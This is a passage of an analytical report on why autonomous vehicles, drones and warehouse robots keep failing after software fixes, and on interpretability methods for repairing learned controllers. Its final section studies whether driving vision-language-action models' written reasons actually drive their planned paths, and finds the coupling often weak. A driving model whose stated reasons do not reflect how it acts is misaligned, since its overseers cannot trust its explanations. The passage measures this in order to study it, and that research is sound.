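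Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an interaction between two parts of the software. One keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and had been in use for some time without causing this problem. The other predicts what nearby road users intend to do. Waymo changed the prediction method in a release dated 20 August, which it deployed widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

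Engineers changed one part of the system, and an unchanged part behaved badly as a result. Interactions like this make it hard to put a limit on what an update can affect. Waymo does not state in the filing whether either part is learned. In general descriptions of its cars, it says that learned models predict other road users, so the changed part was probably learned. The feature for priority vehicles could be a written rule, a learned behaviour or a mixture.

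Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update, and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It reported no collisions and attributed 12 traffic citations to the defect.

### Violations after the fix

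The problem probably extended beyond those 12 citations. Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the other eight violations had some other cause or were missing from Waymo's list. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first happened in May, it came three months before the release that Waymo blames.

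Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations in the next two weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because installation took until 17 November. The delay can't explain the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

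*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus was flashing red lights and had two stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

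A district camera would record this violation and the earlier ones in much the same way, but they call for different repairs. In the autumn, the software treated the car as an obstruction. In January, the car stopped correctly, requested help and received a wrong answer, so the recurrence alone doesn't prove that the November fix failed to correct the defect it was meant for. Better driving software might have made the January request unnecessary. Engineers could also stop a remote assistant from overruling the car when its sensors detect an extended arm, but a car that misread a parked bus might then wait beside it indefinitely.

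On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Most of the violations could have come after the fix even if the fix reduced the rate per mile. If the count runs from May 2025 to the opening of the query, the period after the fix is about 1.8 times as long as the period before it. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled between October 2025 and the following spring. If it averaged 1.5 times its earlier level after the fix, an unchanged rate per mile would put 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 violations after the fix for each one before it, or 73% of the total. A smaller majority would then mean that the rate had fallen. The query does show that violations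 continued after the fix, and an agency that expected the fix to end them has good reason to ask why.

Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. The last reported case seems to be from 25 March, when a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus, and the NTSB is reviewing it, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Austin recorded four violations in the six weeks to mid-January. At that rate, there would have been about 13 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so luck is unlikely to explain why there were no citations. But a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police decide to issue a ticket. We also can't tell from Waymo's claim whether it changed the driving software, the instructions to remote staff or the routes.

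It is also unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers. Austin police issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing school buses while Waymo received 24. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers who received one ticket did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with that figure treats its whole fleet as one driver. A fleet meets far more buses than one person does, so it would receive a second ticket sooner even if it were just as careful. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Pickford's figure is still relevant, because correcting a fleet's shared software ought to correct every car at once.

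### Freeway construction zones

The first freeway failure came on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including improved awareness of closures and response to them.

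On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on another ride in May, described signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

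Waymo's filing gives the cause as putting too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." These are two different faults. If a car fails to recognise the zone, it cannot take the closure into account, and engineers have to improve its perception. If it recognises the zone but gives priority to another hazard, such as a lorry drifting towards it, the fault is in how it ranks hazards, not in its perception. "And/or" leaves open whether different cars failed for different reasons, both faults were present in each car, or Waymo could not tell. The filing also does not identify which of the parts involved were learned.

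The remedy addresses both possible faults. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may already be inside one. Slowing down helps whichever fault let the car in, but only if the car detects where it is. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to use remote assistance more when a car enters a zone. The January bus incident suggests that the benefit of remote assistance depends on the training and information that the assistants receive.

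Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and says it first returned to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, possibly because passengers came back later than the cars.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, again in the Bay Area. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted its permit on 11 November, citing a recurring problem that earlier corrections had not solved.

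The Interstate 280 incident shows that a repair can cover fewer situations than the weakness behind it. The June software included a better response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo's filing, the improvement applies only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A rolling police blockade on an open freeway has no cones to suggest a construction zone, so the improvement may not apply there. It is not yet public whether the three cars on Route 101 had the same fault as in May or a new one.

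### Flooded roads

In the flooding case, a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was potentially too flooded to cross, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car could apparently detect the danger, so the fault lay in the choice of response, but it is unknown whether a learned model made that choice.

Waymo had no permanent repair ready, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy. NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. The changes narrowed the operational design domain but did not fix the faulty response. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets. A weather limit works only if the company knows where water will collect, which is hard to predict because a blocked drain can flood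 a street in ordinary rain.

### Amazon's drones

Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have twice crashed in pairs. In December 2024, two of them fell from around 200 feet within minutes of each other during tests in light rain near Pendleton, Oregon. Federal investigators traced the crashes to faulty lidar readings, which a software update had made more likely in rain. The readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software cut power to the motors. Nothing in this account suggests that a learned component was involved, and a hand-written rule that stops the motors on landing could fail in the same way.

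Amazon's previous drone model had switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground, but the MK30 did not. Although Amazon has disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes, a second sensor unaffected by rain is the obvious safeguard against this error. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them that spring with altered software.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, a few minutes apart. A learned detector may have missed the crane, the sensors may not have covered it, or the drones may have relied on a map made before the crane went up. The cause isn't clear from public accounts, so the role of learning is unknown. Amazon restarted the service within days and added visual inspections of the area for moving obstructions such as cranes. The inspections reduce the danger but don't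 improve the drones' own ability to detect obstacles.

The following month, an MK30 caught an overhead internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, then made a controlled landing. Inspectors looking for cranes might miss a thin cable in a customer's garden. It is also unknown whether a learned component contributed to this accident.

### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. The company had to cancel thousands of orders. Its robots run on rails across the top of a large grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. Central software assigns their routes.

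Ocado explained the fire but not the collision. The software may have sent robots to the same place, a robot may not have been where the software recorded it, or a wheel or brake may have failed. A proof that planned routes never cross would rule out only the first. It is unknown whether any learned component was involved, and in 2021 the industry usually used hand-written route planning.

The damage was far out of proportion to the original error. A simulation would count this as one collision, the same as two robots touching at walking pace. The harm from a routing error depends partly on batteries, fire barriers and sprinklers, which no change to the controller can improve.

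### Repair by restriction

When engineers don't know how to correct a fault, they can keep the machine away from the situations that trigger it. Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure in its construction-zone recall, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such a restriction takes effect immediately and works even if the model is too opaque for engineers to diagnose the fault.

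Waymo could also have suspended some of its driving in response to the school bus problem. Austin's school district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the software was fixed. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, which covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours, and would have cost the company far more than giving up freeways. Waymo could also point to the rest of its safety record, and passengers who took human-driven taxis instead might have been in more danger overall.

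In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations if its software is demonstrably breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo would have had to pay the drivers, but the service could have kept running while engineers collected evidence about the repair.

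A restriction makes the machine more reliable but less adaptable, because it becomes safer by handling fewer conditions. A fleet that stays off freeways also provides no evidence of whether its new software can handle freeway closures, yet California will not lift its restriction until Waymo demonstrates that it can. Waymo says it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. Staged closures and simulation can supply further cases, provided they resemble the closures that the earlier software failed to handle.

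Restrictions also have to match the fault. California's restriction covers freeways, where speed makes an error more dangerous, but the same cars still encounter roadworks on city streets. If the fault is in recognising closures, it may be present there too, but do less harm.

### Which explanation fits

Critics and companies have attributed repeated failures like these to opaque models, poor testing, human error or fleet growth. More than one of these explanations may apply, and the record makes some easier to tell apart than others.

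Fleet growth explains rising totals. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while crashes per million miles fell. But fleet growth doesn't explain why the 16 freeway incursions with known dates happened on only four days, with one on the first, five on the second, seven on the third and three on the fourth. Independent failures in a growing fleet would be more scattered. When every car runs the same software and one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same until somebody stops them. The paired drone crashes look similar to these clustered incursions.

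This clustering also makes a clean record weaker statistical evidence, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. If 1,000 cars pass the same closure correctly, that is closer to one independent success than to 1,000, and the fleet could still fail at the next layout.

Human error has been established in only one case, when a remote assistant gave a wrong answer on 12 January. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which may include the wording of the question, the quality of the video or the time allowed for a reply. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised wider concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote assistants. The 12 January case doesn't show how many of the other violations began with a remote assistant's mistake.

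The evidence for inadequate testing is stronger in the bus case. Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September, and the first violation it traces to that release came on 22 September. Its tests had missed a common and legally important situation. The fix also passed validation, but the violations then resumed. Tests of the driving software may not be able to catch some of these later violations, such as the one in January.

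Such failures are hard to find in small tests. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 2,000 encounters a week for 20 weeks, or 40,000 in total, the 33 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by late January would mean a failure rate of about one in 1,200. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session with seven Austin buses. If the cars made 100 passes, the chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate was 8%. Waymo described the session as data collection, which was a sensible use of it, because four hours without a violation would have shown very little.

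Opacity is the hardest explanation to assess. In the bus case, it did not prevent a diagnosis. Within weeks, Waymo traced the fault to the software's calculation that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. The prediction model behind that calculation may be thoroughly opaque, but Waymo could interpret its output well enough to locate this one fault.

The "and/or" in the freeway filing would be consistent with engineers being unable to see inside the relevant model, with cars failing in different ways, or with a lawyer wanting a description broad enough to cover every incident. Engineers could distinguish the two faults by replaying the recordings from 18 May in a simulator, with the closed lanes correctly marked by hand. If a car now stayed out of the lanes, it had originally failed to recognise the closure. If it still drove between the cones, the software's priorities were wrong. The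 test requires a point in the software where a person can mark a lane as closed. The readable objects and maps in Waymo's software may provide one, but the filing reports no such test.

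## Experiments with readable internal representations

To replay a failure with the closed lane marked correctly, engineers need a place in the software to mark it. Some research teams build such a place into the controller, some write the whole policy in a readable form, and others look for readable features in a network after training. Each approach helps with repairs only if the readable part causes the action, a person can change the action by editing that part, and the change still works in new conditions.

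### A picture decoded from the hidden state

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in CARLA using a camera and lidar. The network compresses recent sensor images into 288 numbers, its hidden state. One branch turns these numbers into driving commands, and another turns them into a simple overhead picture showing the road and lane markings, the planned route, a green box for each nearby road user and a red box for the car. The team supplied the correct pictures during training, and afterwards the network generated its own.

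Over 10,000 frames, the drawn pictures differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average can be low even when vehicles are missing, because most of each picture is road and background. Leaving out a car that covers 40 of the 4,096 pixels adds at most 0.01 to the error for that frame.

The pictures were more informative about individual crashes. In one, the car hit a vehicle at an intersection, and the picture had no box for that vehicle, which was barely visible in the low-resolution camera image. In the other, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the picture showed it entirely in its own lane. Almost every vehicle in the training data had kept to its lane. The first crash suggests that the car needs sharper images, and the second suggests that it needs more training examples of vehicles straying from their lanes.

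These diagnoses are plausible but untested. The driving branch doesn't receive the picture, so adding the missing vehicle to it wouldn't stop the car from hitting that vehicle. The driving branch may also use information that the drawing branch doesn't. To test the first diagnosis, engineers could alter the hidden state until the missing box appeared, then check whether the car braked. Chen and colleagues only inspected the pictures, and they concede that their method gives no insight into how the model makes decisions.

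The second crash also shows that learned pictures can be unreliable in new conditions. The drawing branch had the same gap in its training data as the driving branch, so its picture was wrong in the kind of scene where an engineer would most need it.

If a planner receives only readable outputs, those outputs cause its actions. Look's textbook planners worked this way, using only UniAD's detected vehicles, forecasts and road map. Waymo's robotaxis keep readable objects and maps alongside the network's internal codes. If the planner uses both, marking a lane as closed on the map may not keep the car out, because the codes may still represent the lane as open. Engineers could measure how much the plan depends on the map by changing the map while keeping the codes fixed.

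### Decision trees as driving policies

In the decision trees of Paleja and colleagues, the readable rules are the policy, so they directly cause the action. One tree lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the angular velocity is positive, the tree sets the main engine to 2.1 × (tilt) + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × (tilt) − 0.5. At a tilt of 0.1 radians, it sets the main engine to 0.41 and the side engines to 0.48.

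Such trees are hard to train because training relies on small adjustments that improve the result, and a small change to a yes-or-no question usually leaves the result unchanged. Earlier researchers therefore trained a "fuzzy" tree, in which each question combines all the inputs and gives a probability of "yes", and then converted it into a readable tree. Suppose a fuzzy question multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1, adds the results and subtracts 1. Inputs of 0 and 3 give 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of "yes". The conversion keeps only the input with the largest multiplier, so the question becomes whether 2 × (first input) − 1 is positive. For the same inputs this gives −1, so the answer becomes "no".

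Paleja and colleagues make this conversion at every step of training and use the fuzzy version only to work out how to adjust the weights, so the tree that earns the reward is the same one that people read. The table compares average rewards on three simulated driving tasks. In the ring and figure-of-eight tasks, the car has to keep traffic flowing smoothly. Higher rewards are better, but they can't be compared across tasks.

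| Policy | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring | Figure of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | 465 | 1,248 | 1,033 |
| The fuzzy tree after conversion | −43,526 | 665 | 323 |
| Paleja's tree, two inputs per formula | 459 | 1,280 | 1,089 |
| Ordinary tree trained with DAgger to copy the large network | 395 | 1,249 | 1,114 |
| Medium network | 468 | 1,240 | 1,078 |
| Large network | 478 | 1,012 | 1,104 |

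The second row shows that a readable copy can be misleading. The converted tree drives completely differently from the fuzzy tree it was made from, so studying it is a poor way to understand the original.

The trees' advantage of up to 33% over neural networks comes from the multi-lane ring and is measured against the average of three networks. The best of the three scored 1,240, only about 3% below the best tree. The large network's result also varied widely between training runs. These tasks are therefore good evidence that a readable policy can match a network, but weak evidence that it drives better.

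Making the tree more readable lowered its score in the spacecraft task. With eight final formulas, the tree scored 190 when each formula could use one input, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight inputs. The large network scored 299. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing, so an engineer could accept a simpler tree that still scores above that.

### Checking and editing a tree

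Trees are much easier to verify than networks. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a follow-up study, shows that verification time for a tree grows only in proportion to the number of questions times the number of inputs. Each final formula applies to a box-shaped range of inputs, and a linear formula reaches its highest value at a corner of the box. Suppose one formula applies to gaps of 0 to 5 metres and sets the acceleration to 0.4 × gap − 3 m/s². Its highest value is −1, at 5 metres, so the car always brakes at 1 m/s² or more under this formula. A tree with 16 formulas needs 16 such checks.

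A person can also correct a tree by changing a threshold. If the car starts braking too late, an engineer can raise the distance at which it switches to the braking formula, then repeat the checks. Paleja and colleagues suggest this use but do not test it. They also leave the question of whether people can predict what a tree will do and notice its errors to a later user study. They ran a tree on one of 14 small robot cars driving in a figure of eight, with a display that highlighted the active branch. This shows that the display works during driving, but not that people can use it to find faults.

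An edit to one of the tree's questions applies whenever the car reaches that question, including in new conditions, but the tree may lack the inputs those conditions require. In the single-lane ring, the policy receives 44 numbers, the positions and speeds of 22 vehicles, and has no input for a 23rd vehicle or a cone. The networks in the comparison have the same limitation.

More inputs and finer distinctions require bigger trees. The follow-up study proves that a tree with enough formulas can approximate any continuous policy, but the number needed can be large. Dividing each of 12 inputs into a high and a low range gives 4,096 combinations. Engineers could still verify a tree of that size, but nobody could keep it all in mind. Paleja and colleagues accept that harder tasks may need trees too large for ordinary users to interpret, although experts could still examine parts of them.

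### Behaviour trees for industrial robots

A behaviour tree organises a robot's actions into steps and fallbacks. For example, it might make an arm pick up a part, try another grip if the part slips, and call for help if that fails too. Each step can be a written routine or a learned skill, so the tree can stay small while the skills handle the details.

Örebro University's *Humans need to understand* describes several projects of this kind by researchers who also work for industrial companies. Marco Iannotta's models have a structure that people can follow, within which a robot can adapt its movements to obstacles or an object's size. He argues that robots can be both flexible and easy to oversee, despite the traditional trade-off between the two. His colleague David Cáceres Domínguez developed a method for learning behaviour trees from human demonstrations, and says that a robot learned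 a task from a single demonstration. The article gives no success rates, so it does not show how well these robots handle unfamiliar objects or obstacles.

The structure of a behaviour tree determines the order of the steps, and a person can change that order directly. Reordering the steps would fix an arm that lifts a box before confirming its grip, but not one that squeezes too hard because of a learned grip model. To fix that, engineers would have to retrain the model or limit its output.

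### Training a network to have clearer features

A decision tree that steers from camera images would need an input for every pixel or a separate system to describe the scene, so many researchers keep the large network and try to make its features readable. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds a term to the training objective that rewards features for responding to different parts of the image. The driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes and from 58.6 to 70.7 on the simulator's public leaderboard. Stop-sign violations on the first set of routes increased from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre, which the researchers attribute to faster driving over stop markings painted on the road.

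The evidence of better driving is stronger than the evidence of better interpretability. To measure interpretability, the researchers compared heat maps of the network's activity with the positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the heat maps covered 30% of the area of these objects, up from 9%. But only about 2% of the highlighted area fell on the objects, the same as before. This suggests that the new maps simply highlighted about three times as much of the image. The researchers also did not switch off individual features to check what each one did.

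### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in a network that engineers have already trained. Call the network's activity at one point *x*, a list of numbers. An encoder turns *x* into a list of feature strengths, keeps the *k* strongest and sets the rest to zero. The result is *z*. A decoder then rebuilds the activity as *Dz*, where each column of the matrix *D* is the pattern of activity that one feature stands for. Training adjusts the encoder and *D* to minimise the average of

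‖*x* − *Dz*‖²,

the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activity.

The limit on active features makes them potentially readable. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, both 3 whenever a car is ahead, and only one feature may be active. A feature with the pattern (1, 1) can rebuild (3, 3) exactly, while one with the pattern (1, 0) can rebuild (3, 0) at best, with a squared error of 9. Training therefore favours the (1, 1) feature, and engineers can try to name it by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest.

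Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a sparse autoencoder into GTRS, a planner that scores a list of candidate paths and picks the best. They placed it just before the parts of the network that predict each component of the EPDMS score used by NAVSIM. Those parts received only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity, so the features affected the planner's choices. Some features were fairly easy to name, such as several that responded to a vehicle ahead and one that responded to yellow road markings at left turns. But 64 of the 256 features were active for each path, so a full explanation of one decision would still be long.

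The autoencoder preserved 99.5% of the variation in the network's activity, but the EPDMS score fell from 0.524 to 0.496, so the lost 0.5% evidently mattered for driving.

### Switching off three features

To find features that were causing bad decisions, Motzkus and Bernhard estimated how much each feature affected each predicted score. They multiplied the feature's deviation from its average strength by the change in the score per unit of strength. For example, if a feature is 2 above its average and each unit lowers a score by 0.1, its estimated effect is −0.2. They then reset the most influential features to their averages, one at a time, and measured how the scores changed.

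Feature 177 had a negative effect on several scores. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also influenced several scores. The team set all three to zero in every scene, without retraining the planner.

| NAVSIM measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
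| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The share of plans that left the road fell from 25% to 12%, while progress fell by 16%. In Motzkus and Bernhard's examples, the modified planner replaces fast, risky paths with slower ones that stay in the lane.

The overall score changed a lot, but it is unclear how much of the change depended on finding the right features. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report using separate data to choose the features and to test the result, so the choice may have fitted peculiarities of the test scenes. They also don't report what happens when they switch off three random features. There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features from 256, and some would probably raise the score by luck.

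The team's comparison of autoencoders is another reason for caution. One with 1,024 features, 128 of them active, scored 0.552 with nothing switched off, better than the original planner. Another, with 128 features, scored 0.418. Small disturbances to the network's activity can therefore raise or lower the score substantially. The score with the three features switched off was 0.096 higher than that of the same autoencoder with nothing switched off, but only 0.041 higher than that of the best autoencoder in the comparison.

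Slower driving may also explain part of the improvement. NAVSIM checks only four seconds of driving, and a car that covers less ground in that time has fewer chances to leave the road. Engineers could test this by slowing the original planner's paths until its progress also fell to 0.538, then comparing the other scores.

The experiment shows that people can change how a planner drives by altering a few features, but not that they used an understanding of those features to decide what to change. Motzkus and Bernhard selected feature 177 for its effect on the scores and don't say what it responds to. If it helps the car pull out around an obstacle, switching it off everywhere could leave the car stuck at roadworks. A better test would choose the features in one group of cities and measure the result in others, with enough blocked lanes to reveal such a side effect.

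Retraining may also undo the correction, because the retrained network may represent the same things with different patterns of activity. Engineers would then probably have to train a new autoencoder and find the features again. An edited threshold in a decision tree is easier to carry over because it still refers to a named input.

### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard also found a fault that people can understand. Feature 58, which responds to a car close ahead, influenced the predicted traffic-light score. They think the planner learned this from a correlation in the data, because cars often queue at lights. A car ahead doesn't cause a light to be red, so the planner might misjudge a red light when no other car is waiting, much as a controller that relies on the brake light fails to start braking.

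Engineers could try to fix this by blocking the feature's influence on the traffic-light score while leaving its influence on the collision scores intact. The collision scores depend on it, since the features for a car ahead affected those scores much more strongly when the team examined paths likely to hit the car in front. But NAVSIM could hardly show whether the fix worked, because the planner already scores 0.9987 for traffic lights. The test would need many scenes with a red light and no car waiting, and many with a stationary car and no light.

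In another planner, iPad, removing the image from the rear camera did not change the features at all. A list of the car's sensors would not show this. Engineers who had assumed that the planner checked behind the car before changing lanes would now know to retrain it or add a separate check.

The same method could show whether the RAPTOR drone policy uses the thrust-to-weight ratio that a probe found in its memory. Engineers could shift the memory towards the pattern for a heavier drone and check whether the policy commands more thrust. The 12 coefficients in Neural-Fly would need a different test because they have no individual meanings.

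### What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

Readable features are most useful for repairs when the action depends only on them. In a concept bottleneck, the model first estimates a fixed list of human-named concepts, then chooses its action from those estimates alone. The modified Motional planner uses this design, with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

The objection to a concept bottleneck is that people can't list in advance everything that matters on a road. If two scenes have the same concept values, the model must act the same way in both. Suppose the list includes "cones nearby" and "no vehicle ahead" but not "lane closed", and one in ten coned lanes is closed. If the car always drives on, it will enter every closed lane, and if it always stops, it will stop needlessly at nine coned lanes out of ten. A network without the bottleneck might tell open lanes from closed ones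 by the arrangement of the cones.

The Motional result shows that this need not reduce performance much in familiar conditions, since adding the labels barely changed the planner's driving scores. The objection is about unfamiliar conditions, so the result doesn't resolve it. The labels also often described the scene incorrectly. The planner may have driven well because the strength of each label carried information that its name doesn't convey. If so, the bottleneck restricts the planner less than it seems to, but the labels are also less readable.

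Look's textbook planner is a clearer example of the drawback, because it tended to leave the route where UniAD's road map omitted a turn. The picture in Chen and colleagues' model also leaves out cones and traffic lights. The car can still react to a cone, because the driving branch doesn't depend on the picture, but an engineer can't tell from the picture whether the network registered the cone.

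Engineers can add a concept, such as a closed lane, once they know it is missing. They need labelled examples and have to retrain the part of the controller that chooses the action. A fixed list of concepts therefore limits how well a controller handles surprises more than it limits adaptation between releases. An unnamed channel for everything the list omits would help with surprises, but then correcting a named concept might no longer correct the action.

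## Tests of whether a driving model's stated reasons match its actions

A driving model that writes its reasons in ordinary language can mention a closed lane or a fallen tree even if no engineer made a label for one. But the reasons it writes may not reflect how it chose its path. To test this, researchers edit the written reasons and check whether the planned path changes too, much as they do with sparse autoencoder features.

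### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Nvidia's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model with openly released weights. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes its two parts. The first, a vision-language model, takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a short reason for a driving decision, for example that the car should slow down because the light ahead is red. The second, a network called the action expert, generates the car's path, which covers the next 6.4 seconds in Alpamayo-1.5.

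The action expert learns to turn random noise into a path. During training, engineers mix the correct action *a* with noise *ε* to get

*z* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*,

where *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action. If the correct value is 1 and the noise is 5, the halfway mixture is 3 and the right prediction is −4. In operation, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions step by step until it has a path.

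At every layer, the action expert can use everything the vision-language model has processed, including the images, the car's motion and the written reason. The path can therefore depend almost entirely on the images.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Nvidia researchers, explains why developers want driving models to give written reasons. Models trained on large amounts of general data may cope better with situations that driving recordings rarely contain, and people can read the reasons and compare them with traffic rules. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tree fallen across the lane. General knowledge is enough to work out that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line allows the car to cross into it.

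Driving training improves Alpamayo's paths. In tests by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) for *CausalDriveBench*, Alpamayo-1.5's average path error over three seconds was 1.31 metres, against 1.79 metres for the general-purpose model it descends from. The 27% improvement reflects all of the driving training, so it doesn't show that writing reasons helped. According to Chembu and colleagues, Nvidia found that rewarding the model only for good reasoning made its paths less accurate, so it added a reward for agreement between reason and path.

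A driving model may be able to plan well without writing out its reasons. Tang and colleagues list a planner, OneVL, that replaces the written reason with six internal codes. It scored 88.8 on NAVSIM and took 4.5 seconds, while a version with written reasons scored 88.3 and took 6.6 seconds.

### Editing the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four models had written and generated the paths again from the same images. Two were Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1. The third, AutoVLA, writes its reason and its path as one sequence, choosing each piece of the path from a list of short movements. The fourth, ORION, answers several rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into an internal code, from which another network generates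 the path.

Rewording a reason can change a model's output slightly even if the meaning stays the same, so the team also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the paraphrase's effect. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6. The table gives the average results in metres. For scale, the last column shows how far the path moved when the team blanked the cameras.

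| Model and data set | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Meaningless filler | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia data | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia data | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia data | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
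| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect, but it was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, or 23% if we compare only the end points of the paths.

How weak that effect is depends on the edits. Changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right should move the path by only a metre or two, even if the car follows the new decision fully. Changing "stop" into "keep going" should move it much further. For a car travelling at 10 m/s that could brake at 4 m/s², the stopping path and the continuing path would be 21 metres apart on average over 6.4 seconds. An average effect of 0.64 metres could therefore mean that the path shifts slightly in most scenes, or that the car follows the new decision fully in a few scenes and not at all in the rest.

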